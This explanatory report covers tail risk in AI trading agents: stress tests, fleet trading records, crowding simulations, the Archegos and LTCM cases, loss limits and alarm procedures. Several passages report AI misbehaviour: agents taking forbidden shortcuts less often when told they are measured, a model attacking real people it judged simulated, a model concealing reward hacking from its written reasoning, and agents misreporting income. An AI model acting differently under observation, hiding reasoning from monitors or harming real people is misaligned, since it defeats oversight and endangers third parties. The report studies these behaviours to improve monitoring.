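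*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on whether agents behave differently when told that their behaviour is being measured. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in one test environment. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative, but the design is easy to copy.

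For the put-selling test, the operator would add such a line to half of the runs and compare the crash losses. If the average loss under the Sharpe ratio falls from 27% to 8%, the agent takes less risk when it is told about the test, and even the 27% may be too low. If the losses don't change, the agent may behave consistently, or it may have recognised the test in both halves.

The wording of the prompts can also affect the result. *where we are on evaluation awareness* cites a review by METR, an independent evaluator, in which Claude Opus 4.6 behaved well on the original prompts from a published test but not on paraphrased versions. METR suspected that training had fitted the model to the original prompts. An operator should therefore write new prompts and keep them private.

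*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which a model acted covertly more often when researchers removed its thoughts about being tested, and less often when they inserted such thoughts. Most operators can't edit the reasoning of a supplier's model, but they can make their tests more realistic by copying screens and messages from the live system. Barton and colleagues did this with 416 situations from their own agents.

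An agent that believes nothing is real could also become more reckless. During one of AISI's security tests in July, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. In some situations it attacked even though it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. The paper advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation.

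The same advice applies to a trading agent that sells 50,000 puts because it treats the money as imaginary. It might make the same mistake with a real account. A good test result is weaker evidence than a bad one, so the operator should next give the agent a small live account and check whether its crash loss stays close to its level in the test.

### Six months of records from two fleets

The largest public record of how such agents trade comes from Barton and colleagues, whose laboratory built and ran two fleets in 2026. In the first, 3,505 customer accounts traded 12 memecoins, which are highly speculative tokens, with real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March. Only 16% of the accounts finished with a profit. In one hour, 1,544 of the agents bought the same token.

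The second fleet is more useful for studying leverage. Between June and August, its customers created more than 500 agents to trade perpetual futures, contracts that track an asset's price, allow leverage and never expire. Most accounts held $10,000 of simulated money and traded at live prices, while six customers also used small amounts of real money. The exchange or its simulation liquidated (closed) a position when the collateral behind it nearly ran out.

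Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal bands by how volatile the asset's price had been. The last column below converts their volatility figures into a typical day's gain or loss at five times leverage, assuming hourly price moves are independent.

| Volatility band | Typical hourly price move | Median leverage | Median position | Share liquidated | Typical daily gain or loss, share of collateral |
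|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 0.31% | 5× | $3,500 | 0.7% | 8% |
| Second | 0.49% | 5× | $4,000 | 2.2% | 12% |
| Third | 0.70% | 5× | $5,000 | 4.6% | 17% |
| Fourth | 0.94% | 5× | $5,140 | 3.9% | 23% |
| Fifth | 1.22% | 5× | $5,405 | 3.6% | 30% |
| Wildest | 1.75% | 5× | $5,000 | 4.3% | 43% |

The agents' median leverage was 5x in every volatility band, although volatility was 5.7 times as high in the most volatile band as in the least volatile. To take the same risk per dollar of collateral in both, the agents would have had to cut their leverage from 5x to about 0.9x in the most volatile band. They also tended to take larger positions in the more volatile assets.

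The 205 positions that ended in liquidation were 3.2% of all positions but accounted for 74% of the gross loss. An operator who checked 30 random positions would have had a 38% chance of seeing no liquidations and therefore badly underestimating the losses.

The liquidations were also concentrated among momentum agents whose customers had set the trading frequency to its maximum. A momentum strategy buys what has been rising and bets against what has been falling. These 70 agents held about 11% of the positions but had 128 of the liquidations, or 62%. Roughly 18% of their positions were liquidated, compared with 1.4% of all other positions. Momentum agents with a lower frequency setting had no liquidations in 411 positions.

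The laboratory also asked agents to calculate and state how far the price could move before liquidation, before they traded. They did so for 45% of new positions, but it didn't change the sizes they chose. Positions with a stated distance ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others. Stating the distance probably didn't cause the extra liquidations. Barton and colleagues think agents tended to state it for more aggressive trades.

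A typical liquidation here caused a significant but survivable loss. A $5,000 position with five times leverage ties up $1,000 of collateral, a tenth of a $10,000 account, and most of these positions could not lose more than their collateral. The leverage was also visible, so the record is more an example of badly managed tail risk than of hidden tail risk.

The simulation probably understated losses. It ignored both the effect of trades on prices and the regular payments that holders of perpetual futures make to each other, and it liquidated positions later than the real exchange would have. Most of the active agents used the same language model, so agents using other models might behave differently.

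Barton and colleagues have a commercial interest in these agents. Their main conclusion is that the software around a model matters more than the model, which suits a company that builds such software. But they report that their second fleet lost $217,000 and did worse than a sample of human retail traders, and they disclose that they had to retract three earlier findings. These disclosures make their unflattering results about leverage and liquidation fairly credible.

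### What to monitor in a live agent

Settings are the easiest risk factor to monitor because an operator can see them before the agent trades. In the second fleet, each extra level on the risk slider raised leverage by about 0.4, and customers who named a leverage in their written instructions largely got it. The operator should record every change to a setting, prompt or memory file, and repeat the stress test afterwards. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later.

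The operator also has to check the orders, because an agent may not follow its settings. Agents in the first fleet usually followed the frequency slider when it conflicted with written instructions, but those in the second often followed the instructions instead. The operator should look for missing orders too, because an error once left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective automatic exits. A review of completed trades would not have revealed this while the positions were open.

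Another useful signal is which orders an outside limit blocks. Xue had five leading models make a year of weekly decisions, while a separate risk program cut or blocked excessive positions. All five asked for less exposure on average after an intervention, but the program intervened again at the next decision between 61% and 85% of the time. When Xue hid the risk reports from the models, their exposure also fell over the year, and for two of the five it fell by more than it had with the reports. So an operator should not assume that an agent learns its limits from being told about them.

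To monitor leverage, the operator can multiply each position's leverage by the asset's typical daily price move, as in the last column of the table. An alert at 20% of collateral would cover the three most volatile bands, where every position with five times leverage is worth reviewing. This calculation needs only the broker's records and market prices, but it does not work for options, which need full revaluation every day.

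The operator should separately compare each agent's exposure before and after every significant loss. Barton and colleagues found that recent profits and losses had little effect on position size, but an average across hundreds of agents could hide a few that double their stakes after losing. The agent in the earlier example doubled its holding after each $5 fall. An alert at the first doubling would have come after a loss of $20,000, well before the loss reached $300,000.

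Alerts help only if someone has time to respond. In a sudden crash, that person may have only minutes, so the most important limits should block orders automatically.

### Written reasoning and internal activations

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning is worth keeping and searching. It may show, for example, that an agent plans to keep doubling its position until the price recovers, a dangerous rule that no list of positions could reveal. But an agent whose reasoning looks harmless may still be taking a large risk.

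The reasoning agents give is sometimes wrong. Barton and colleagues found agents that reported income from payments that did not exist in their simulated market. Xue asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to divide a portfolio among 51 shares, and the model repeatedly put a combined 1.6 times its capital into the two classes of Alphabet shares, whose prices move almost identically. Its explanations treated them as separate opportunities, so the concentration was obvious only from the positions.

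Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take at most about six minutes. Choosing to sell a put is much simpler, so an agent could do it without writing down any useful reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties that monitoring depends on are weakening faster than AISI expected.

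Training can make a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The model failed to mention 11.2% of the times it exploited a flaw in its scoring at the start of the run, and 36.4% by the end (results quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Rewarding an agent for reassuring explanations could have the same effect. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), more capable models are also likely to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

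Activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes text, might contain information that the agent doesn't write down. Barton and colleagues tested this by giving a small open model the text that the trading agent had seen, along with the agent's order. They used the small model's activations to predict which positions would end in liquidation, and compared these predictions with ones based on 25 ordinary features. Each method could flag 10% of the positions.

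| Method | Liquidations caught, out of 205 | Flagged positions that ended in liquidation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | About 20 | 3.2% |
| Ordinary features | 57 | 8.9% |
| Activations | 71 | 11.1% |

Using the activations caught 14 more liquidations but still missed 134, and nearly nine in ten alerts were false alarms. The improvement appeared only once the small model had processed the order, so the method could screen orders but not warn that an agent was about to place a dangerous one. The activations also came from a different model, so they provide no evidence about the trading agent's internal state. Barton and colleagues call the result provisional.

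Xue looked for an earlier warning in the agents' written plans. A program turned each plan into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and Xue measured how much the plans varied. In the main analysis, the plans became more alike in the four weeks before 85% to 97.5% of the large losses, depending on how the program represented the text. Activations from a small open model that read the plans showed a similar pattern.

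These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because the analysis covered ten losses in each 52-week run, and the four-week periods before them could include as many as 40 of the 52 weeks. A warning that is on for most of the year would precede most losses even if it had no predictive value. Xue writes that the results do not prove the method could predict failures in real use.

When Xue asked three models for portfolio weights without any explanation, there were no plans to analyse. The weights alone distinguished the weeks before a loss from normal weeks with 86% accuracy for GPT-5.5, but only 64% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 59% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 50% for guessing. An operator with limited time would do better to calculate each agent's crash loss every day, since that works for any model and does not depend on what the agent writes.

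## Adding up exposure across agents, accounts and lenders

A firm that runs many agents can check each one carefully and still take far more risk than it intended, because one crash may cause losses for all of them. Lenders face the same problem when a client borrows from several of them, and so do supervisors when many firms hold similar positions.

### Fifty agents within their limits

Suppose a firm has $100 million of capital and runs 50 trading agents. Each agent is allowed to lose at most 2% of the firm's capital, or $2 million, in a crash, and all 50 would lose that full amount. The firm's own limit is a loss of 20% of its capital. As in the running example, each agent has a 0.8% chance of a crash in any given month.

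| | Agents crash independently | One crash hits all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly loss from crashes, share of capital | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Chance of a month without a crash | 67% | 99.2% |
| Usual loss in a month with a crash | 2% | 100% |
| 99% VaR, one month | 4% | 0% |
| 97.5% ES, one month | 4.7% | 32% |
| Chance of losing more than 20% in a month | Less than one in a trillion | 0.8% |

If the agents crash independently, the firm suffers a small loss about every third month and almost never a serious one. If they crash together, it has a 62% chance of losing everything within ten years. VaR again misses the rare crash, so it wrongly rates the second case as safer.

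Some risk systems combine the figures for separate portfolios with a formula that allows for diversification:

total = L × √(N + N × (N − 1) × ρ)

Here L is the figure for each agent, N is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between them.

| Assumed correlation | Total for 50 agents at 2% each |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14% |
| 0.02 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 34% |
| 0.3 | 56% |
| 1 | 100% |

A firm that assumes no correlation would report a total of 14% and conclude that it is well within its limit, but a correlation only slightly above 0.02 would put it over. Past returns are a poor guide to the true correlation, since agents that sell crash insurance can have unrelated returns in every ordinary month and still take large losses on the same day.

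For stress losses, the firm should add up what every agent would lose in the crash instead of using the formula, because a stress test already assumes that the crash has happened. Here, those losses total 100%. To keep the total within 20%, the agents' losses would have to average 0.4% each.

The sum has to use the same scenario for every agent. If 25 of the agents sell puts and the other 25 sell calls, the firm might lose 50% in a crash or 50% in a sudden rally. Adding each agent's worst case would give 100%, although no single market move could cause that loss. Profits can offset losses in the sum, but only if the firm can use them in time. A gain at one broker does not help with a margin call due at another within the hour.

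### Archegos and its brokers

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager in New York. Its collapse in March 2021 cost Credit Suisse about $5.5 billion. The bank's directors hired a law firm to find out why, and the firm's findings appear in the *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

Archegos held most of its positions at the bank through swaps. In these swaps, the client receives the gain on a share or pays the loss, without owning the share. The bank typically buys the share to offset its side of the deal. If the client cannot pay, the bank is left holding shares that have just fallen in price.

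Until 2019, Archegos posted margin of about 20% on its swaps. It then asked for better terms, and Credit Suisse cut the rate to 7.5%. The bank also fixed the margin in dollars when each swap began, often for two years. On an invented $100 million swap, this works as follows:

| Value of the shares | Margin the bank holds | Margin as a share of the position |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $7.5 million | 7.5% |
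| $150 million | $7.5 million | 5% |
| $200 million | $7.5 million | 3.75% |

As the shares rose, the bank's margin therefore covered a smaller part of what it could lose. By September 2020, margin on the swaps averaged 5.9%. Archegos could also withdraw its gains, and it took out $2.4 billion between 11 and 19 March 2021. It defaulted a week later.

Credit Suisse could not see the accounts Archegos held with at least six other brokers. The bank's five largest positions with Archegos each equaled three to seven days of trading volume in the stock. But the bank had only about a fifth of Archegos's total positions, roughly $24 billion out of $120 billion. If Archegos split each position in the same proportion, its full holding in each of those five stocks equaled 15 to 35 days of trading volume.

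In February, Archegos told Credit Suisse that it had $6.6 billion in cash and spare margin, which gave the bank some comfort. But any other broker that relied on that figure was counting the same money. Treasury agents could repeat this mistake inside one company. Suppose three subsidiaries each have an agent that treats the group's $20 million credit line as its reserve. If each subsidiary would need $15 million in the same crisis, all three agents pass their own tests, but the group is $25 million short.

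Archegos collapsed in the week of Monday 22 March. Its largest holding, the media company ViacomCBS, began to fall on Monday, and Tencent Music fell 20% on Wednesday. That evening Credit Suisse warned of a $2.7 billion margin call, and Archegos replied that it could not pay. Other brokers' calls had already used up its cash. On Thursday it told all its brokers that it had $120 billion of gross exposure and only $9 billion to $10 billion of equity, and asked them to hold off while it sold gradually. They refused, and Credit Suisse declared a default on Friday morning.

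The bank's risk figures had been inconsistent. On 5 March, one model put the bank's potential loss from an Archegos default at about $220,000, at 95% confidence. The estimate was low partly because Archegos had recently posted another $500 million in collateral.

The stress tests were better, but they applied similar shocks to the whole market. Archegos could improve its stress-test results by betting against share indices, and the bank encouraged it to do so. A client with $10 billion in a few shares and a $7 billion bet against the index would lose $0.6 billion if everything fell 20%, but $4 billion if only the shares it held fell, by 40%. A set of common scenarios therefore needs some that shock the largest combined holdings and leave the rest of the market unchanged.

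Credit Suisse knew enough about the risk to act before its loss on Archegos. Archegos broke the bank's stress limit almost every week from July 2020. Archegos had repeatedly said that it held similar positions elsewhere, and in February an analyst warned that all the brokers would try to sell at once. The bank had the right to demand more margin at three days' notice but never did so because it feared losing the client. A broker that cannot see all of a client's positions can still protect itself by requiring more margin as a position grows, both in value and relative to the market.

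### Long-Term Capital Management and crowded trades

Even a complete view of one client doesn't show who else holds the same positions. The US hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) failed in 1998 largely for this reason.

LTCM looked for pairs of similar securities with slightly different prices. It bought the cheaper one, bet against the more expensive one and waited for the gap to close. The gaps were tiny, so the fund borrowed heavily, and at the start of 1998 its assets were more than 25 times its capital of about $4.7 billion. It also sold long-dated options on share indices. The trades covered many countries and markets, and appeared from past prices to be only weakly related.

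Banks and other hedge funds had copied many of the trades of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), which bet that price gaps between similar assets would close. When Russia defaulted in August 1998, investors everywhere rushed into the safest and most easily traded assets, and the gaps widened instead. Firms that had lost money on these trades had to sell, which widened the gaps further and caused more losses for everyone who still held the same positions. LTCM lost over $500 million on a single day and 44% of its capital that month. In September, 14 banks and brokers put $3.6 billion into the fund in a rescue that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged.

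LTCM lost far more on interest-rate swaps and share options than on Russia. Those markets had no strong economic link to a Russian default, but the same firms had positions in all of them. A stress test based only on how prices moved together in the past would have missed this overlap. The tester also has to ask who else holds the position and what would force them to sell.

Crowding can also cause slower losses. Sury, in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, points to the summer of 2025, when funds that buy some shares and bet against others lost an estimated 4% in under two months while the market rose 8%. Sury expects funds to end up in the same positions if they build on the same two or three language models and read the same news.

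### Evidence on whether AI agents crowd together

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested how alike the models are. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and set aside the part of each decision that responded to the gap between price and true value. What remained was still correlated across models. If σ² is the variance of this remainder for one model and ρ the average correlation, the average of N models has a variance of

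(1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. The estimated variance was 0.021 for a single model and 0.010 for an unlimited number, so adding models removes at most about half of it. Pairs of more capable models were more alike, but coming from the same company made no significant difference. With only seven models, the link to capability is suggestive at best. Still, a firm cannot assume it has diversified just because it buys from two suppliers.

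Similar behaviour isn't necessarily harmful. Ross and colleagues also ran a simulated market in which the agents saw an estimate of the share's true value. The price stayed closer to that value when the agents made up more of the market. Then every agent received unanimous commentary that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. When only AI agents were trading, pricing errors rose to five to seven times their level in a market of random traders.

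Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated something closer to a flash crash. They asked three models what they would do with 300 shares after various price moves, with and without a fake headline about a regulatory investigation. They then created agents that bought and sold with the same probabilities as the models, each deciding once every four minutes. The share's underlying value stayed at $100, and a separate group of traders bought whenever the price fell below that.

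The table gives the average deepest fall in price with 400 agents.

| Shock | No agents | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| Steady selling by someone else | 2.6% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| Crash that starts elsewhere | 9.2% | 9.2% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

All three models sold in response to the headline, usually their whole position, but they reacted differently to falling prices. DeepSeek often sold once it was losing money, which turned a 9.2% crash into a 17.3% one. Luna did not respond to price moves and had no effect on the crash. The widely quoted 17.3% therefore reflects DeepSeek's selling behavior and shouldn't be generalized to other AI agents.

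Hard limits outside the model removed the effect. They stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of a full position, and the crash returned to 9.2%. A stop-loss order, which sells the position at the same threshold, can protect a single agent but made the crash worse when hundreds used it. The first sales pushed other agents past their own thresholds, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs.

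The main finding held across many changes to the simulation, though the size of the effect varied a lot. The crash reached 35.9% when the DeepSeek agents decided every minute, and 13.3% when each agent had its own schedule. In a market with twice as many value traders, the agents deepened the fall from 4.6% to 8.6%. The basic market was thin enough that selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents were enough for the fake headline to cause a crash every time. That is about 1% of the agent accounts Robinhood had reported by September, but those agents would all have to hold the same share and use the same model.

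### When agents steady prices and when they deepen a crash

The two simulations gave different results mainly because their agents had different information. Ross and colleagues' agents could compare the price with a good estimate of the share's value, so they had a reason to buy when the price fell below it. Wang and Saxena's agents saw only the price, its recent changes, their own profit or loss and perhaps a headline. Without an estimate of value, DeepSeek treated the fall itself as a reason to sell.

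Agents are therefore likely to make prices more accurate when they have reliable, independent estimates of value and trade on the gap between those estimates and the market price. They are likely to make a crash worse when they sell because prices are falling, or when they all believe the same false report. A real crash is probably closer to the second case, because estimates of value become much less reliable when prices move quickly.

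Even when news is accurate, too many agents acting on it at once can push a price too far. In one of Wang and Saxena's tests, the share really did lose 8% of its value, but the agents' selling pushed the price about another 10% below the new value before it recovered.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, modelled AI agents that manage many clients' savings. Kohli estimates that all these agents' views together are worth only about two independent opinions, given how heavily consumers rely on one chatbot. This doesn't independently confirm the earlier result, because the estimate uses Ross and colleagues' figure for the correlation between models.

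More surprisingly, Kohli found that having agents use the same model did not worsen market-wide selling. The agents' opinions mostly led them to move money from one stock to another. The broad sell-offs came from automatic rules that cut every holding when volatility rose or an account had lost 15%. Varying these rules, spreading out the trades and capping how much they could trade at once made the worst price falls the agents caused 63% smaller. Spreading clients across more AI companies had almost no effect.

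Sharing a model mattered far more when the model itself failed. False information that reached only one provider's agents lowered the market by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients, and by 0.19% if it served 10%. Wang and Saxena found that mixing models helped somewhat even in an ordinary crash, reducing the fall from 17.3% to 12.8%, but only because a third of the agents then used Luna, which does not sell on price. A second model helps if it behaves differently under stress, which a firm has to test.

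Outside these simulations, the evidence is limited and mixed. Ren and colleagues describe Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents herded less than people did, and another study in which models copied analysts' ratings from their instructions. They found no study that measured herding among AI agents in live trading across firms. The 1,544 agents in Barton and colleagues' study that bought the same token in the same hour are a striking example of crowding, but one laboratory had built them all.

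### A procedure for firms, brokers and supervisors

The same four steps work at each level, with different data.

1. Give every agent an identifier that stays the same across accounts, and link it to the owner, the operator, the AI model and version, and any agent that created it.
2. Reprice every agent's positions under the same scenarios, then add up the losses and the demands for cash in each scenario.
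3. Group the results by AI model and by automatic selling rule.
4. Add up each holding across agents and compare the total with how much of it normally trades.

Companies already have a standard identifying code, the legal entity identifier, which banks use when they report derivatives. AI agents appear to have no equivalent. A firm can create its own codes, but a broker that receives an order from a customer's agent may not know which model placed it or whether the customer runs other agents elsewhere.

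For the second step, a firm should include at least one broad crash, one sudden rally and one fall limited to its largest combined holdings. Brokers and supervisors can ask everyone to use the same scenarios, so that the results can be added together. The Bank of England has begun to examine the market as a whole by simulating agents herding during sell-offs (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). By October it was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector (Claims Journal, 2026, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*).

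The third step should include a scenario in which a model fails. If 30 of a firm's 50 agents use one model, the firm can calculate what it would lose if a faulty update made all 30 sell everything on the same morning. Grouping agents by selling rule matters just as much, given Kohli's results, but the rules may be in prompts that only the operator can read.

For the fourth step, suppose each of the 50 agents holds shares worth 3% of a stock's daily trading. One agent that limits itself to a tenth of the day's trading can sell out in under a third of a day. The whole firm, under the same limit, would need 15 days. The speed of selling matters too. In Wang and Saxena's market, 400 agents held 120,000 shares between them. An ordinary seller could sell that many in ten minutes and lower the price by 2.6%, but agents reacting to the headline within four minutes lowered it by over 9%.

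A broker can also test for crowding among its customers. A standard herding measure compares the share of traders who buy a stock with the share expected by chance. Suppose about half of all trades are purchases, and 1,000 agents trade a stock in one hour. If 850 of them buy, the gap is 35 percentage points. If the agents chose independently, the gap would typically be just over one point.

Supervisors could monitor the total flow of trades from AI agents. Kohli built an index from the size of that flow, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices. In 240 simulated economies, it explained 56% of the variation in later agent-driven sell-offs, while concentration among AI companies explained none. Platforms could contribute encrypted totals without revealing any client's trades. But the test used variations of Kohli's own model, so the index could do much worse in a real market.

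| | Can add up | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | All its own agents, accounts, prompts and loans | Other firms' positions, and when its lenders will ask for cash |
| Broker | All customers' positions at that broker | Customers' positions and debts elsewhere, and often the model and instructions behind an order |
| Supervisor | Reports from many firms and brokers | Firms outside its authority, changes since the last report, and what agents will do when prices fall |

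Even when all the data exist, combined exposure figures can arrive too late to be useful. Credit Suisse's risk committees used figures that were four to six weeks old, while Archegos went from apparently ample cash to default in four days. An agent can build a position much faster than that, so a firm should repeat the four steps at least daily. A broker can ask large customers for their total exposure and require more margin if they refuse. A supervisor is unlikely to get every firm's positions each day, but it could collect the few largest combined holdings and act on those first.

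## Limits on what an agent can lose, and what to do when exposure is found

An operator who can measure an agent's exposure must still decide how much of it to allow. The put seller from the stress tests, for example, has $1 million of capital and has sold 50,000 one-month puts with a strike of 90 on an index at 100. It collects $3,670 a month and would lose about $605,000 in a 20% crash.

### Four limits applied to the same agent

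A good limit should stop the put seller without blocking safer strategies. The table compares the put seller with two funds that have the same capital. The index fund holds $1 million of shares and borrows nothing. The hedged fund holds the same shares and has also bought 10,000 of the puts, enough to protect all the shares. Volatility is 20% a year, and options count towards position size at their strike value.

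| Limit | Put seller | Index fund | Hedged fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-day 99% VaR of $30,000 | $8,400: allowed | $29,300: allowed | $27,600: allowed |
| Total position size of $1 million | $4.5 million: blocked | $1 million: allowed | $1.9 million: blocked |
| Loss of $300,000 in a 20% crash | $605,000: blocked | $200,000: allowed | $79,000: allowed |
| Maximum possible loss of $300,000 | $4.5 million: blocked | $1 million: blocked | $101,000: allowed |

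The VaR limit allows the put seller and comes close to blocking the index fund, even though the fund would lose only a third as much in the crash. The put seller's VaR assumes that implied volatility stays at 20%. If implied volatility rises to 26% as the index falls, the VaR is about $25,000, which is still within the limit. If it stays at 20%, the agent could sell about 180,000 puts before its VaR reached the $30,000 limit, and a 20% crash would then cost it more than twice its capital.

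The limit on total position size stops the put seller, but it also stops the hedged fund because it counts puts that protect the account the same way as puts that endanger it. A cap on the size of each order is much weaker, because an agent limited to selling 1,000 puts per order can still sell 50,000 in 50 orders.

The stress-loss limit gives a sensible result in all three cases. It would let the put seller keep about half its puts. It would also have stopped LJM, whose own stress test showed a 61.4% loss days before the funds collapsed. Its weakness is that an agent can place losses between the chosen scenarios.

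A limit on maximum possible loss would catch the package of options described earlier, whose losses all fell between the tested scenarios. At expiry, the value of a portfolio of options on one index changes direction only at the strikes, so a program can find the worst loss by checking the portfolio's value at an index level of zero and at each strike, then checking whether losses keep growing above the highest strike.

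However, a limit on losses also severely restricts honest strategies. The index fund fails it because shares could in theory fall to zero. The put seller could sell only about 3,300 puts, for $245 a month, unless it also bought protection. If it bought a put with a strike of 80 for each one it sold, it could hold about 30,000 pairs with a maximum loss of $300,000. Priced at 20% implied volatility, the protective puts would cost almost nothing, but traders usually charge more for distant puts. At 35%, they would cost more than half of the premium.

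An operator can reasonably set a stress-loss limit for every agent and a maximum-loss limit for any agent that trades options. VaR can stay as a check on losses on ordinary days. The operator also needs enough cash for margin calls, because a broker can close a position long before it reaches its maximum loss.

### What current options agents enforce

The limit that would help most is a maximum loss calculated and enforced before a trade is entered, but few options agents have one. In Wang and Saxena's October survey of 26 systems, 13 could incur unbounded losses. Of the 22 that could place orders, 10 enforced a pre-trade limit outside the AI model, and only 4 calculated and enforced a maximum loss beforehand.

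Even the figure of 10 overstates how common maximum-loss limits are, because six of those systems come from a group of little-used projects that Wang and Saxena picked for their variety of designs. Among the 15 order-placing systems that brokers run or that had at least 20 stars on GitHub, only 4 had such a limit. One person, assisted by language models, scored what each system is supposed to do according to its public documents and code. Individual scores could therefore be wrong, but the shortage of maximum-loss limits is clear.

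Four of the 13 systems with unbounded loss capped order size, but that is not enough to limit losses. In the spread from the stress-test discussion, removing the protective leg (the bought put) raises the maximum loss from $400 to $9,900. The position has one sold contract with or without that put, so a cap on the number of contracts sold does not distinguish between the two.

An honest agent can be left without the protective leg by accident. It may sell one put before it can buy the protective one, or it may close the protective put first. Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers calculate the worst loss of the whole order and of each leg alone, and reject the order if any of these losses exceeds the account's cap. Applied strictly, this rule would block many sensible spreads, including this one in an account with a $1,000 cap. Submitting both legs as a single order, as one system in the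 survey does, reduces the risk of ending up with only one. The broker should also check any order that closes a protective leg.

Requiring a human to approve orders gives only limited protection. Seventeen of the 26 systems can trade without a mandatory human step. IBKR's and TradeStation's systems require customers to approve every order but still allow trades with unbounded losses. A customer approving an uncovered put may notice only that it pays a premium. At tastytrade, the agent must request a trial run before it trades, but it can then approve the trade itself.

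Brokers are in the best position to prevent unbounded losses. Robinhood and Alpaca don't let agents sell uncovered options, so their limits hold even if an agent's own code checks nothing. Wang and Saxena estimate that a separate approval level for agents that excludes uncovered selling would remove unbounded losses from the other six broker systems. They found no public report of a loss by an autonomous options agent, so brokers still have a chance to make this change before a large loss.

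Limits outside the model also work for agents that learn. *Tail-Safe Stochastic-Control SPX-VIX Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) describes a hedging system that checks each proposed trade against bounds on position, trading speed and CVaR, and records which bound changed the trade. An operator could use that record to see which bounds the agent's proposed trades repeatedly exceed. The paper's tests used only synthetic markets.

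### Charging for tail exposure when the agent takes it

A limit stops an agent at a boundary but gives it no reason to stay well inside. To give agents that reason, the operator has to change the score it uses to train, instruct or rank them.

The simplest method is to charge the agent each month for what its positions would lose in a crash, whether or not a crash happens. Suppose the charge is 1% of the loss in the 20% scenario, which assumes one such crash every 100 months. The put seller earns $3,670 and pays $6,050, so it scores −$2,380 even in a quiet month. An index fund that earns an average of $5,000 a month pays $2,000, so its average score is $3,000.

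The result depends on the rate. At 0.5%, the put seller would pay only $3,025, and selling puts would improve its score again. An operator unsure how often crashes happen should therefore keep the stress-loss limit as well. The operator should also not deduct the full loss again when a crash comes, because that would charge the agent twice and may lead it to turn down insurance business worth having.

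*OrderGrad* (2026) includes a small simulation of how the score changes an agent's choices. The agent could divide its money among a high-yield asset, a defensive asset, a balanced asset and a little cash. In a disaster, the high-yield asset fell 50% to 70% at once, while the defensive asset gained. Disasters occurred in 10% of training runs and 35% of test runs.

| | Trained on average results | Trained on the worst 20% of results |
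|---|---|---|
| Money in the high-yield asset | 70.2% | 16.0% |
| Average return | 14.6% | 10.7% |
| Runs that lost money | 35.3% | 0.47% |

The safer agent's average return was about four percentage points lower. In a run without a disaster, the returns built into the simulation imply a gain of more than 30% for the riskier agent and about 10% for the safer one, so an operator who compared them only in calm periods would choose the wrong agent. The experiment is a toy, and it gave the agent many disasters to learn from.

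Gelissen and Yuan (2026), in *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning*, put a similar charge into a more realistic system that trades US and Chinese shares and gold. In each period, the system simulates many possible returns and deducts a charge based on the CVaR of the agent's current positions. It had a Sharpe ratio of 2.31 over 22 months, but that period is too short to show much about whether the charge controlled tail risk.

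Any such charge depends on the quality of the simulated crashes behind it. The agents that Chen and colleagues trained on real option-market data reduced tail losses by 3.3% compared with the standard hedge over three training runs, while those trained on simulated prices with changing volatility reduced them by 1.1%. Estimating rare losses also requires very large simulations. With 10,000 simulated outcomes, a charge based on the worst 0.1% rests on ten of them. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) fits a curve to the large losses and uses it to estimate the rarest ones, which helps if the curve has the right shape.

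Deferring credit is a weaker alternative. An operator might wait three years before counting an agent's gains towards a larger allocation, and cancel them if a crash comes first. But the agent in the running example would probably get through the three years without a crash. Foster and Young also showed that deferral does not prevent gaming unless someone can see the positions. An operator that can see them can charge for the exposure on the first day, so it doesn't need to wait.

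### What to do after an alarm

An alarm might come from a stress test, a blocked order, an unexpected margin call or a mismatch with the broker's records. The operator should respond in this order:

1. Freeze new risk. Block orders that would raise the agent's stress loss, cancel such orders if they are still open, and stop new borrowing. Keep allowing trades that reduce the loss, and let a treasury agent's wages and other due payments go out.
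2. Verify the positions. Get them from the broker, reprice them independently, and look for missing protective legs, stale prices and other accounts.
3. Decide whether to hedge, reduce slowly or close at once.
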